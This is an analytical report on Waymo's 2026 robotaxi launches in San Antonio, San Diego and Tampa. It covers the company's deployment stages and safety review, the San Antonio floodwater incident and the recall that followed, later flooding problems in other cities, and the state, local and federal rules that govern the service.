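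The greater danger is a wrong answer. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe advice. His office replied that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo "casts doubt on this claim". A car may well reject a path that would hit a cyclist, since its sensors can detect the cyclist. It is less able to catch a wrong answer to a question it asked because it couldn't work out the answer itself.

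### From mapping to open access

Waymo takes each city through roughly the same stages, from mapping the streets to dropping the interest list. In the employee-only stage, the cars carry Waymo staff and their guests.

All the dates in this table are from 2026, except that San Antonio's early stages may have begun before then.

| Stage | San Antonio | San Diego | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Before February 24 | Before July 8 | Under way in May |
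| Driving with a specialist | Before February 24 | Until at least July 8 | Until at least July 8 |
| Employee-only rides | Before February 24 | Between July 8 and September 1 | Between July 8 and September 1 |
| First riders from the interest list | February 24 | September 1 | September 1 |
| Open to everyone | October 14 | October 14 | October 14 |

Only the last two stages have exact dates. In its October announcement, Waymo (2026) did not date the earlier work in San Antonio. In San Diego and Tampa, the cars still had specialists on July 8, so the employee-only stage lasted less than eight weeks.

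Waymo moved especially fast in Tampa. It was mapping the city in May, as it told county planners, and carried its first public riders within four months. It had probably started mapping earlier, but still had little time for local testing. The company seems confident that what its system learned elsewhere applies in a new city.

Waymo uses the tests with a specialist to check whether that confidence is justified on local streets. In the months before launch, it also shows police and firefighters how to deal with its cars. It then tests the rest of the service, including pickups and the app, on its employees, who are unlikely to be upset by a bad drop-off. The Times of San Diego reporter's hosted ride in August took place during this employee-only stage.

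Waymo needed another state approval before it could charge for rides in its new San Diego area. The California Public Utilities Commission granted it on August 14, and public rides began 18 days later.

Waymo keeps testing after it opens a city. When Dallas opened to everyone in August, Waymo was about to start driving on the city's freeways without specialists, which it called the "final step" before offering freeway rides to the public. It will likely do something similar in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa before offering freeway trips there.

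### Who decides that a city is ready?

Waymo reviews the system's safety before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or makes a major software change, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò and colleagues set out the twelve criteria it uses:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How attackers could get in and what harm they could do |
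| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it responds when other people cause a dangerous situation |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
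| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff deal with the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring for new dangers after launch |

In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo can compare its system with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than average human driving, because many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. In the left-turn example, a test might have the oncoming car suddenly speed up, then compare how well the Waymo Driver and the model driver avoid a crash.

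Each criterion has an owner within Waymo, who writes a report on the proposed release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual rollout or a cap on miles in a particular city. A separate team within Waymo checks the process.

The paper doesn't include the scores the system must reach. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is reasonable for a common standard, but it doesn't prevent Waymo from publishing its own targets. Without those targets, outsiders can see what Waymo checks but not by how much a city passed.

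The board also weighs the twelve results together without a formula, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. This lets the board consider unusual local risks, but leaves room for commercial pressure, because its members work for a company that wants to expand.

After a launch, Waymo compares the cars' actual performance with its predictions. The public can't yet do the same for these three cities, because Waymo's published crash comparisons cover five other cities. If staff find a new danger, Waymo can suspend all or part of a service, as it did in San Antonio.

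## Why did San Antonio lose its service from April to September?

On the night of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater on the road ahead, slowed down and drove into it. The water carried the car into Salado Creek. Waymo suspended its service in the city and did not carry public riders there again for almost five months.

Some local reports garble the order of events. The dates below follow federal documents where those exist.

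| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Floodwater strands an empty Waymo near McCullough Avenue |
| April 20 | Floodwater sweeps another empty Waymo into Salado Creek |
| April 24 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| May 11 | The federal regulator asks Waymo for the missing remedy |
| May 20 | Flash floods strand Waymos in Atlanta |
| Late May | Waymo pauses service in five more cities, then reopens them |
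| Mid-September | Waymo resumes service in San Antonio |
| November 18 | Waymos get stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco |

### The two April floods

About two weeks before the creek incident, another Waymo was caught in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a San Antonio Express-News article reprinted by Government Technology. Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt, Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported for Texas Public Radio in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Little else is known about the earlier flood, including whether Waymo changed anything because of it. The company was still operating in the city when the bigger storm arrived.

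FOX 4 placed the second flood on Tuesday, April 21, but Waymo's filing dates it to Monday, April 20. The car stayed in the creek until Friday. The city's park police let Waymo reach the car by a trail along the creek near Pletz Park, and getting it out took most of the day. Waymo thanked the city's first responders, although the fire department told the Express-News that it was not involved in the recovery.

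The car was empty partly by luck. Waymos with passengers had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm in September 2025, after which Waymo paused service there for three days. Nobody was hurt in those cases either. But in June 2025, flash floods in San Antonio killed 13 people, many of them in vehicles that the water had swept off a road.

### Why did the car keep going?

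The best account of the failure is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety defects. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The defect was in the car's response, because on higher-speed roads it might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

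A 40 mph limit is common on main city streets, so "higher-speed" here doesn't mean a freeway. The report doesn't give the speed at which the problem begins.

It doesn't explain the cause either. The form's space for one is blank in the public copy. Several causes are possible, and each would need a different repair. The software may have underestimated the depth of the water, or it may have treated the flood as something to drive through slowly, like a rough patch of road. It might also have accounted for the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped in a fast lane.

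Detecting water is much easier than judging how deep it is. Cameras can detect the shine of a wet surface, but an inch of water and two feet can look alike, especially at night. Lidar doesn't reliably measure the depth either, because still water tends to reflect laser beams away from the car, and muddy water hides the road underneath.

A car could estimate the water's depth if it had a detailed map of the road's height and could see the water's edge. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars do this. The method would fail if the flood had washed away the pavement. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, a report from the news agency UPI, points out that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents.

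A few more inches of water can be enough to carry a car off the road. The Jaguar I-PACE, the model Waymo launched with in San Antonio, weighs roughly 2.2 metric tons, so it floats once it displaces 2.2 cubic meters of water. Its underside measures about 8 square meters, so the water would have to rise about 11 inches above the underside, or roughly 17 inches above the road. A current can push the car off the road in much shallower water, because the water already supports part of its weight and the tires have less grip. The National Weather Service warns that 12 inches of rushing water can carry away most cars.

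Speed makes the decision harder because the car has to make it from much farther away, when its view of the water is worse. With moderate braking, a car needs about 70 feet to stop from 25 mph, but about 180 feet from 40 mph. This may be why Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, though the company hasn't said so.

Waymo can't program its cars to stop for all water, because they would block traffic at every puddle when it rained. The software needs a threshold for stopping. Driving into deep water can drown people, which is far worse than the delay caused by stopping for harmless water, so the car should stop when the software can't determine whether the water is safe to cross. In April, the software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car drove ahead anyway.

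Waymo had known about this kind of danger for years. In a post about weather, Waymo (2019) mentioned Arizona's severe flash floods and said its cars would detect sudden extreme weather and "come to a safe stop until conditions improve", comparing this to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass.

### The recall

In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect to the federal regulator and fixes it by changing software or operating limits, without a workshop visit. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and asks them to take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no outside owners to notify and could make the change itself.

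The recall, number 26E026, covered 3,791 vehicles with the 5th or 6th generation of the Waymo Driver. That was every vehicle Waymo had equipped to drive without a human, including the few dozen in San Antonio. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 had the defect.

On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed the system's operational design domain to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It used weather controls and map changes, and applied the limits to the whole fleet on April 20. Four days later, its Safety Board reviewed the incident and decided to conduct a recall.

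The sources give three dates for the filing. The Next Web (2026) says Waymo filed on April 30, NHTSA's reply says May 1, and the public copy of the report is dated May 6. Federal rules give companies five working days to report a defect after identifying it, so the deadline was May 1. Waymo probably met it and submitted a revised copy a few days later.

These dates show that the recall came before the Atlanta flood. It also didn't take the fleet off the road, and UPI reported in late May that Waymo was operating normally outside the cities it had paused. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) mistakenly says that Waymo responded to the flood by pulling all 3,791 vehicles nationwide, then gradually restored service in places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles.

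The limits were an interim remedy, and Waymo said it was still developing the final one. The limits made a car less likely to reach a flooded road, but the report mentions no change to what the car would do once it got there.

NHTSA replied on May 11 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", it required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. It also reminded the company to file eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones.

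As of early December, there is no sign of an amended report for the flood recall. Waymo may have finished the remedy without a public filing, but outsiders can't check what it consists of or when the cars received it. Waymo has provided this information for another recall, over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists software changes, including better recognition of construction zones and lower speeds inside them.

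Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, has criticized Waymo for making quick fixes and reporting a defect only later. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written about the construction-zone recall, he asked how many other incidents had led to a quick fix but no recall.

His criticism is only partly fair for San Antonio. Waymo took just four days after the April 20 flood to decide on a recall. But its chronology in the report begins on April 20 and omits the car stranded near McCullough Avenue and the earlier floods in Phoenix. Those incidents may have involved slower roads or a different fault. If they didn't, Waymo had earlier warnings of the defect and should have included them.

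### Atlanta and the return that didn't happen

In late April, Waymo seemed to be preparing to reopen service in San Antonio. It said, "We will resume service soon," and its cars were back on the city's streets with specialists at the wheel. The cars were still driving without riders in mid-May, when Navarro and Clayton reported on the recall, and service did not resume that month.

On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several Waymos got stuck. Waymo said only one needed to be recovered and "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of one car standing in water almost up to its headlights.

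All this happened a month after Waymo put its new limits in place. Claims Journal reported that the car that needed recovering had reached the flooded road before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert. Waymo uses these alerts to plan for floods. It told a local newspaper that it also uses other sources of weather information, but evidently those didn't keep its cars out of the water either.

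Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in one of the cars. The newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Knudsen's Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and pulled into a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent "had to manually reverse it". Waymo says its remote staff can't steer its cars, so the agent may have suggested a way out that the car then followed.

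About 15 minutes later, the car drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes. The San Antonio car had slowed down. If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, her car either failed to detect the water or wrongly took it to be shallow, which is a different problem from the one in the recall. Her ride also shows that pulling over, the plan Waymo described in 2019, is only safe if the car can find somewhere dry.

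The newspaper asked Waymo what a car would do about a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a broken water main. Waymo did not answer. The question matters because no forecast would warn the company of such a flood, so it would have to rely on the car.

Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, Houston, Dallas and Austin. News reports counted six cities because they included San Antonio, which had already been without service for a month. Service in Atlanta resumed on May 27, after a week. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Waymo had told CBS News Atlanta that riders could again use the service in every city where it had been paused. That would include San Antonio if taken literally, but the same article described service there as still paused.

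Waymo never fully explained why San Antonio had to wait until September. The defect can't be the whole reason, since cars with the same defect were carrying passengers in other cities. Waymo also opened Houston to everyone in August, although Houston is known for flooding too.

Local geography may explain part of the delay. Creeks in San Antonio can rise very quickly after heavy rain, and many roads cross them at low points. Finding those crossings and deciding when to close each one would take time. Waymo had also lost a car there very publicly and may have wanted to be especially sure before trying again.

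### The September restart

Karlis reported on September 17 that Waymo was picking up San Antonio passengers again. The cars had been driving themselves around the city without customers for a few weeks, according to CultureMap San Antonio. Waymo said it had made its weather alerts react faster to heavy rain and had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route.

These changes target the right problems. Faster alerts might have helped in Atlanta, and better detection could help when rain arrives before any alert. But Waymo hasn't published test results, such as how often the new software stops for deep water or how accurately it judges depth. It also hasn't publicly said whether the update is the final remedy that NHTSA asked for.

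There are no reports of floodwater trapping a Waymo in San Antonio since the restart. That is mildly encouraging, because a stranded robotaxi would probably make the local news. But there are also no reports of the cars handling a serious storm, and the city may not have had rain heavy enough to test them.

San Francisco had that kind of rain on November 18. Several Waymos held up traffic because they couldn't get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). One blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register compiled from press reports.

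Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its service before stopping it completely at about 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Its weather monitoring therefore worked to some extent, but Waymo still had cars on streets that flooded. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) also gave heavy rain and local flooding as the reasons for the pause.

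It is hard to tell whether the cars themselves had improved. The reports describe them as "stuck", "stalled" and "disabled", which could mean that they stopped at the edge of deep water and blocked the street, as the San Antonio car should have done, or that they repeated its mistake by driving in and breaking down. It is also unclear whether these cars had the same update as the ones in San Antonio.

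Five days later, Waymo paused service across the whole Bay Area from 4 a.m. on November 23, ahead of forecast severe storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel.

| What Waymo did | What happened afterward |
|---|---|
| Kept cars off faster roads when flooding was likely (April 20) | Cars still got stuck in Atlanta on May 20 |
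| Made weather alerts react faster (by September) | Cars still got stuck in San Francisco on November 18, after Waymo had reduced service |
| Improved flood detection and routing (by September) | No published test results |
| Paused a whole region before a storm (November 23) | Kept riders out of floodwater, but left them without the service |

Pausing service early is the most reliable of these measures because it keeps the cars off flooded roads. It works best for large storms that forecasters can predict. In a sudden downpour like Atlanta's, the car's software still has to detect and avoid floodwater.

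### What does this mean for Tampa?

Tampa gets about 50 inches of rain a year, most of it between June and September, while San Antonio gets a little over 30. Tampa is low and flat, so heavy rain can collect in the streets faster than the drains can remove it. This standing water is less likely than a Texas creek to sweep a car away, but it can still trap one, and the people inside may have to wade out.

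The recall also covered the 6th generation of the Waymo Driver, which Waymo uses in Tampa. Its newer sensors may be better at spotting floodwater, but Waymo hasn't published any evidence of this. Waymo doesn't offer freeway rides in Tampa, but the danger remains because many of the city's main surface roads have speed limits of 40 mph or more.

Hurricanes are the most destructive threat but probably not the hardest for Waymo to handle. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene pushed a surge of more than six feet into Tampa Bay. Two weeks later, Hurricane Milton dropped more than 18 inches of rain on St. Petersburg, where Waymo hopes to expand. Forecasters usually give days of warning, enough time to suspend the service and move the cars to higher ground.

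Waymo would need to move its cars even if they weren't in use, because seawater can damage electric vehicle batteries and start fires long after the water has gone. San Francisco fire officials warned about this during the November storms.

Ordinary summer thunderstorms, like the one that caused the Atlanta flood, are a harder problem. They form quickly, may flood one neighborhood while the next stays dry, and happen so often that Waymo can't suspend service citywide for each one without becoming unreliable. It would have to close individual streets to its cars within minutes or depend on the cars to turn around at floodwater.

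Waymo has some experience of Florida weather from Miami and Orlando, but it doesn't appear to have published a storm plan for Tampa or any account of how its cars there have handled flooded streets. It began public rides in Tampa near the end of the rainy season, so 2027 will be the first full summer with the service open to everyone.

People in Tampa who don't own a car should not count on Waymo to get them out before a hurricane. If the company does what it did in San Francisco, it will stop service before the storm arrives, when many people need to leave.

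## Who could allow or refuse the service?

The states decided whether Waymo could carry passengers in San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa, and none of the three cities had the legal power to keep it out. California required two approvals, one from its Department of Motor Vehicles and one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Texas required no approval when Waymo took its first San Antonio riders in February 2026, but it did require approval by the time Waymo opened the service to everyone there. Florida has no special permit for robotaxis.

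| | San Diego | San Antonio | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permission | California's motor vehicle department, then the CPUC | None in February; Texas's motor vehicle department since May 28 | No special permit |
| What the company must show | That the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and how it will protect passengers | A signed statement that the cars meet six conditions, and a plan for emergency crews | Nothing in advance, though the cars must meet state requirements |
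| How the state can stop the service | By restricting or suspending its permits | By restricting or suspending its authorization, usually after a warning | No robotaxi permit to withdraw |
| Can the city refuse? | No | No | No |

### San Diego's two approvals

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether autonomous cars can use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether a company can charge people to ride in them. Huneycutt, the CPUC manager who signed the San Diego approval, said that the DMV must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk of crashes, injury or death, and that the CPUC then considers passengers' concerns, such as how they find the right car, how they reach someone for help and what happens if a hostile person approaches.

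Waymo announced its San Diego plans on November 3, 2025, while it was still trying to expand its state permits (Waymo, 2025). The California DMV approved the larger operating area on November 21, more than nine months before the first public ride. With that approval, the state decided that the cars were safe enough for San Diego's streets.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo filed the plan on January 28, 2026, as an advice letter, a form that regulated companies use to ask the commission for a change. The commissioners had voted to license Waymo's paid service in 2023, so their staff could approve the update without another vote. The staff had to check that the plan covered everything the commission's existing rules required, but they had no authority to decide whether robotaxis would be good for San Diego.

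Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Federation of the Blind of California and several chambers of commerce. They generally expected fewer crashes, less drunk driving and easier travel for disabled people. Only one of the 29, the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, has San Diego in its name. Many of the others are from the Bay Area, which is unsurprising because Waymo was also asking to expand in Northern California. The letters are therefore weak evidence of what people in San Diego wanted.

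The only two protests did come from San Diego, from MTS and its Taxicab Advisory Committee.

### Why MTS's protest failed

On November 19, 2025, two days before the DMV's approval, the taxi committee voted to recommend that the MTS board challenge Waymo before both state agencies, Times of San Diego (2025) reported. The board agreed in January by 12 votes to 1, according to KPBS (2026). The board also urged the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to restore cities' right to decide whether to allow driverless vehicles. The DMV had approved the San Diego area nearly eight weeks before the board's vote, so a protest to that agency came too late to prevent the approval.

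MTS made three objections in its letter to the CPUC. It feared that Waymos would shut down and block streets or trolley tracks, disrupting buses, trolleys and its transport for disabled people. It cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry. Finally, it complained that local governments had no authority over where autonomous cars operate, and said cities and counties should have a say in whether the service came to them.

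The taxi committee focused on jobs and small businesses. It pointed out that taxis face more local oversight than companies such as Uber, and argued that a robotaxi service with no local rules would widen the gap. It asked the CPUC to turn Waymo down.

Waymo replied on February 24 that neither protest had claimed its application was incomplete or its safety plan inadequate. It said both protests raised policy objections, which the rules for advice letters don't allow. Waymo added that the commission had already considered local control when it created the program for paid autonomous rides, and had declined to give cities a veto, which would have created a patchwork of local regulations.

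The CPUC's staff agreed with Waymo. A protest against an advice letter must rest on one of six grounds, such as a material error in the company's data or a conflict with the law, and can't be used to challenge a policy the commission has already adopted. Staff said that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and that the effect on taxis and local control belonged in a rulemaking, such as the one already under way, in which the commission writes rules for the whole industry.

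The staff seem to have applied the procedure correctly, but the procedure gave MTS no way to get a decision about its trolley tracks before the launch. The CPUC referred the safety question to the DMV, which had already approved the area. The rulemaking might eventually change the rules, but Waymo could launch without waiting for it.

San Francisco also protested in 2023, after Waymo applied to charge for fully autonomous rides there. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records that the city wanted Waymo to expand in stages, with limits on fleet size and no service downtown or at peak hours. Commission staff ruled that these arguments were not proper grounds for a protest either, and treated the city's filing as an ordinary comment. The commissioners then approved Waymo's paid service for the whole city at all hours.

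During the San Diego review, staff asked Waymo on May 1 how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later. It described its age requirement for accounts, ways of detecting a child in the car and penalties for breaking its terms of service. For disruptions, it described its incident response teams and how it keeps riders informed. The staff did not examine how a large breakdown would affect passengers on a trolley stuck behind a Waymo car.

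Staff then allowed a shortened ten-day period for protests. It received eight letters of support, four of them from groups that had already written in the first round, and nobody protested. The CPUC approved the plan on August 14, after a much longer review than it had needed for Waymo's two previous expansions:

| Expansion | DMV approval | Waymo's CPUC filing | CPUC approval | CPUC review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
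| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 days |
| San José and nearby areas | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 days |
| San Diego and other areas, with the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 days |

The dates don't prove that MTS caused the delay. Waymo took 68 days to file after the DMV's approval, compared with eight or nine days in the earlier cases, and the application also included a new vehicle. The longer review may not have delayed the launch much, because Waymo was still testing in San Diego with specialists at the wheel in July.

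### What San Diego could do after the launch

On September 14, two weeks after the first public rides, the San Diego City Council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" autonomous cars can operate, as Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported. The resolution asked for the power to regulate and did not change Waymo's permission to operate, although the headline of Giraudet (2026), *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, makes it sound like regulation. Waymo opened its San Diego service to everyone a month later.

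The DMV can still restrict a service after it launches. On November 11, it changed Waymo's permit to ban fully autonomous driving on California freeways, calling such driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymos had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before freeway driving can resume. Until then, it can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

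The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere else too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Riders in San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa lost nothing immediately, because Waymo had used freeways in only five of its areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists none of the three cities among them. But San Diego riders now can't take freeway trips until both the DMV and Waymo allow them.

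Local transportation officials renewed their push for local control that same week. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) linked their demand to the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) noted that a video of a Waymo stuck on trolley tracks was also circulating. MTS had warned the CPUC about blocked tracks nine months earlier. One stuck car doesn't show how often cars will block tracks, but it makes the concern harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

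The legislature has given cities a little of what they wanted. Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, which became law on September 30, according to the legislation tracker GovBuddy (2026). The version sent to him required companies to tell local authorities where their cars were during a system-wide failure and to give emergency crews an on-site contact, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office.

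These measures could help MTS clear a blocked trolley line, but they don't let San Diego refuse a service or limit the number of cars. The word "empowers" therefore has a fairly modest meaning in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, which Conklin (2026) wrote for the League of California Cities.

The bill also required remote drivers to live in the United States and hold a US license. This may not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who send guidance to the cars but don't drive them. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), listed "remote assistants" separately from "remote drivers".

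### Texas: from no permission to a signed statement

In Texas, Senate Bill 2205 took effect in September 2017 and let autonomous cars operate without a human driver if they met a few conditions, such as having insurance and being able to obey traffic laws. Companies didn't have to apply for a license, and the law barred cities and state agencies from imposing their own regulations on how the cars operated.

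In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which partly reversed this. The bill removed the ban on regulation by state agencies but kept the one on "political subdivisions", which include cities and counties (Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025), so the state could now license robotaxis but San Antonio still couldn't. The sponsor's statement of purpose in the analysis covers only safety equipment for trucking companies and doesn't mention autonomous cars.

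The new law took effect on September 1, 2025, but the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) first had to write the rules. Companies didn't need an authorization until May 28, 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Waymo began public rides in San Antonio three months before that date and lost a car in the flooded Salado Creek five weeks before it. Waymo therefore had no authorization that TxDMV could suspend at the time, and the company itself decided to stop service.

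Waymo evidently had its authorization by the deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) found 577 Waymo vehicles on the state's register on May 28, compared with 42 for Tesla. Those counts cover all of Texas and don't show how many vehicles were in San Antonio, where the service was still suspended.

To get an authorization, a company signs a statement that its vehicles:

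- can obey traffic laws
- have a device that records data
- comply with federal law
- can reach a safe state, such as stopping, if the driving system fails
- have Texas registration and title
- carry the required insurance

The company must also give the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. TxDMV has to approve any complete application. The authorization is free and never expires. This is a much weaker check than California's, because the company vouches for its own cars and TxDMV doesn't have to be satisfied that they drive safely.

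TxDMV can step in later if a car isn't in safe condition and its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Texas law defines serious bodily injury as an injury that kills, risks death or causes lasting harm. People have been able to report such dangers to the department since May 28, and TxDMV (2026) publicized the complaint process on June 2. The department says it is unlikely to act on anything less serious. A Waymo that blocks a bus for 20 minutes probably wouldn't qualify, but one that drives into floodwater might, even if it is empty, because the next one could have a passenger.

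Even then, TxDMV must explain the danger and give the company a reasonable time to fix it before ordering the cars off the road. If the company doesn't fix it, TxDMV issues a decision, which takes effect after any review, up to 20 days later. The company can then ask for a hearing. If that hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

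TxDMV can suspend an authorization immediately only if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date, so it can't act as quickly against a dangerous car. California's DMV could impose its freeway ban at once.

San Antonio's police can enforce traffic laws, and a ticket for a Waymo goes to the company, but the city can't require a permit or cap the fleet. Texas also counts robotaxi services as transportation network companies, the legal category for Uber and Lyft, whereas the California Public Utilities Commission puts them in a separate category. San Antonio set its own rules for Uber and Lyft in the mid-2010s, but another 2017 state law took that power away.

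City officials have mostly cooperated with Waymo. In April, the park police gave Waymo's crew access to the creek to recover the car, and in October the director of airports endorsed the service. The city had the most control over the service at the airport, which it runs and where it can set terms for pickups.

### Florida's statewide rules

Florida requires less than California or Texas. House Bill 311, which took effect on July 1, 2019, allows a fully autonomous car to operate with no licensed human on board. The law treats the automated driving system as the car's operator. Companies don't have to submit a safety plan like the one Waymo sent to the CPUC or get an authorization like the one Texas requires.

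Robotaxis must be able to obey Florida's traffic laws and reach a safe condition if the self-driving system fails. While carrying passengers or available for rides, each robotaxi must have at least $1 million of liability insurance for deaths, injuries and property damage. The state can take action if a robotaxi breaks these rules, but there is no robotaxi license to suspend.

Tampa can add very little to the state's rules. In section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, the legislature said it wanted uniform rules across the state, and it barred local governments from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on autonomous vehicles. Airports and seaports can still charge fees comparable to those for similar services and choose where the cars stop.

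When a Waymo representative briefed Hillsborough County's transportation planners in May, the company didn't need their approval. The planners could ask about safety and make suggestions, but they couldn't make the launch depend on the answers. Similarly, Tampa can close a flooded road to all traffic and ask Waymo to share its hurricane plan, but it can't make such a plan a condition of operating in the city.

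### What can the federal government do?

Waymo didn't need NHTSA's permission to launch in any of the three cities. The agency doesn't approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can then investigate possible defects, order a recall and seek fines. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

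In the flood recall, NHTSA could demand a remedy, but it left Waymo to decide when to stop and restart service in San Antonio.

States have traditionally licensed drivers and enforced traffic laws, while the federal government has set standards for vehicles. This division is hard to apply to a robotaxi because its driver is part of the vehicle. A state test of how well the software drives could count as a driver's test or as a vehicle standard, and federal law generally stops states from setting vehicle standards that differ from federal ones.

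Early in 2026, members of the House of Representatives considered a draft SELF DRIVE Act that would give the federal government a larger role. It would require companies to prepare a safety case, meaning a documented argument that their system is safe enough, and would limit what states could demand of autonomous vehicles' performance. It would also let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, up from 2,500. The higher limit matters mainly for cars without steering wheels or pedals, and Waymo's current cars have both. States were still making major decisions about Waymo in November, as with California's freeway ban.

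### Should cities have a say?

San Diego Council member Sean Elo-Rivera has argued for local control partly because so many people drive for a living. In ABC 10 News San Diego's *Waymo coming to San Diego in 2026 gets mixed reactions*, he said "as a community we should have some say" when new technologies affect people's lives. He wanted officials to work out Waymo's effect on jobs, and how to soften it, before the service arrived. KPBS quoted another opponent who saw the expansion as a threat to both democracy and livelihoods.

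Cities also deal with the consequences when something goes wrong. A Waymo that stops on the tracks delays MTS's passengers, and local police or firefighters may have to deal with it. Conklin argued that California law had left them with this work because companies didn't have to send anyone to the scene. San Diego's rules are also inconsistent, because MTS regulates taxis but has no authority over robotaxis competing for the same passengers.

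Supporters of statewide rules worry that separate city rules could prevent some trips. San Diego County has 18 cities, and if each had different permits, hours or fleet limits, a passenger might be able to ride to the doctor but not to a pharmacy across the city line. Disability groups wrote to the CPUC that people who can't drive stand to gain a lot from the service, and that a local ban would take it away from them.

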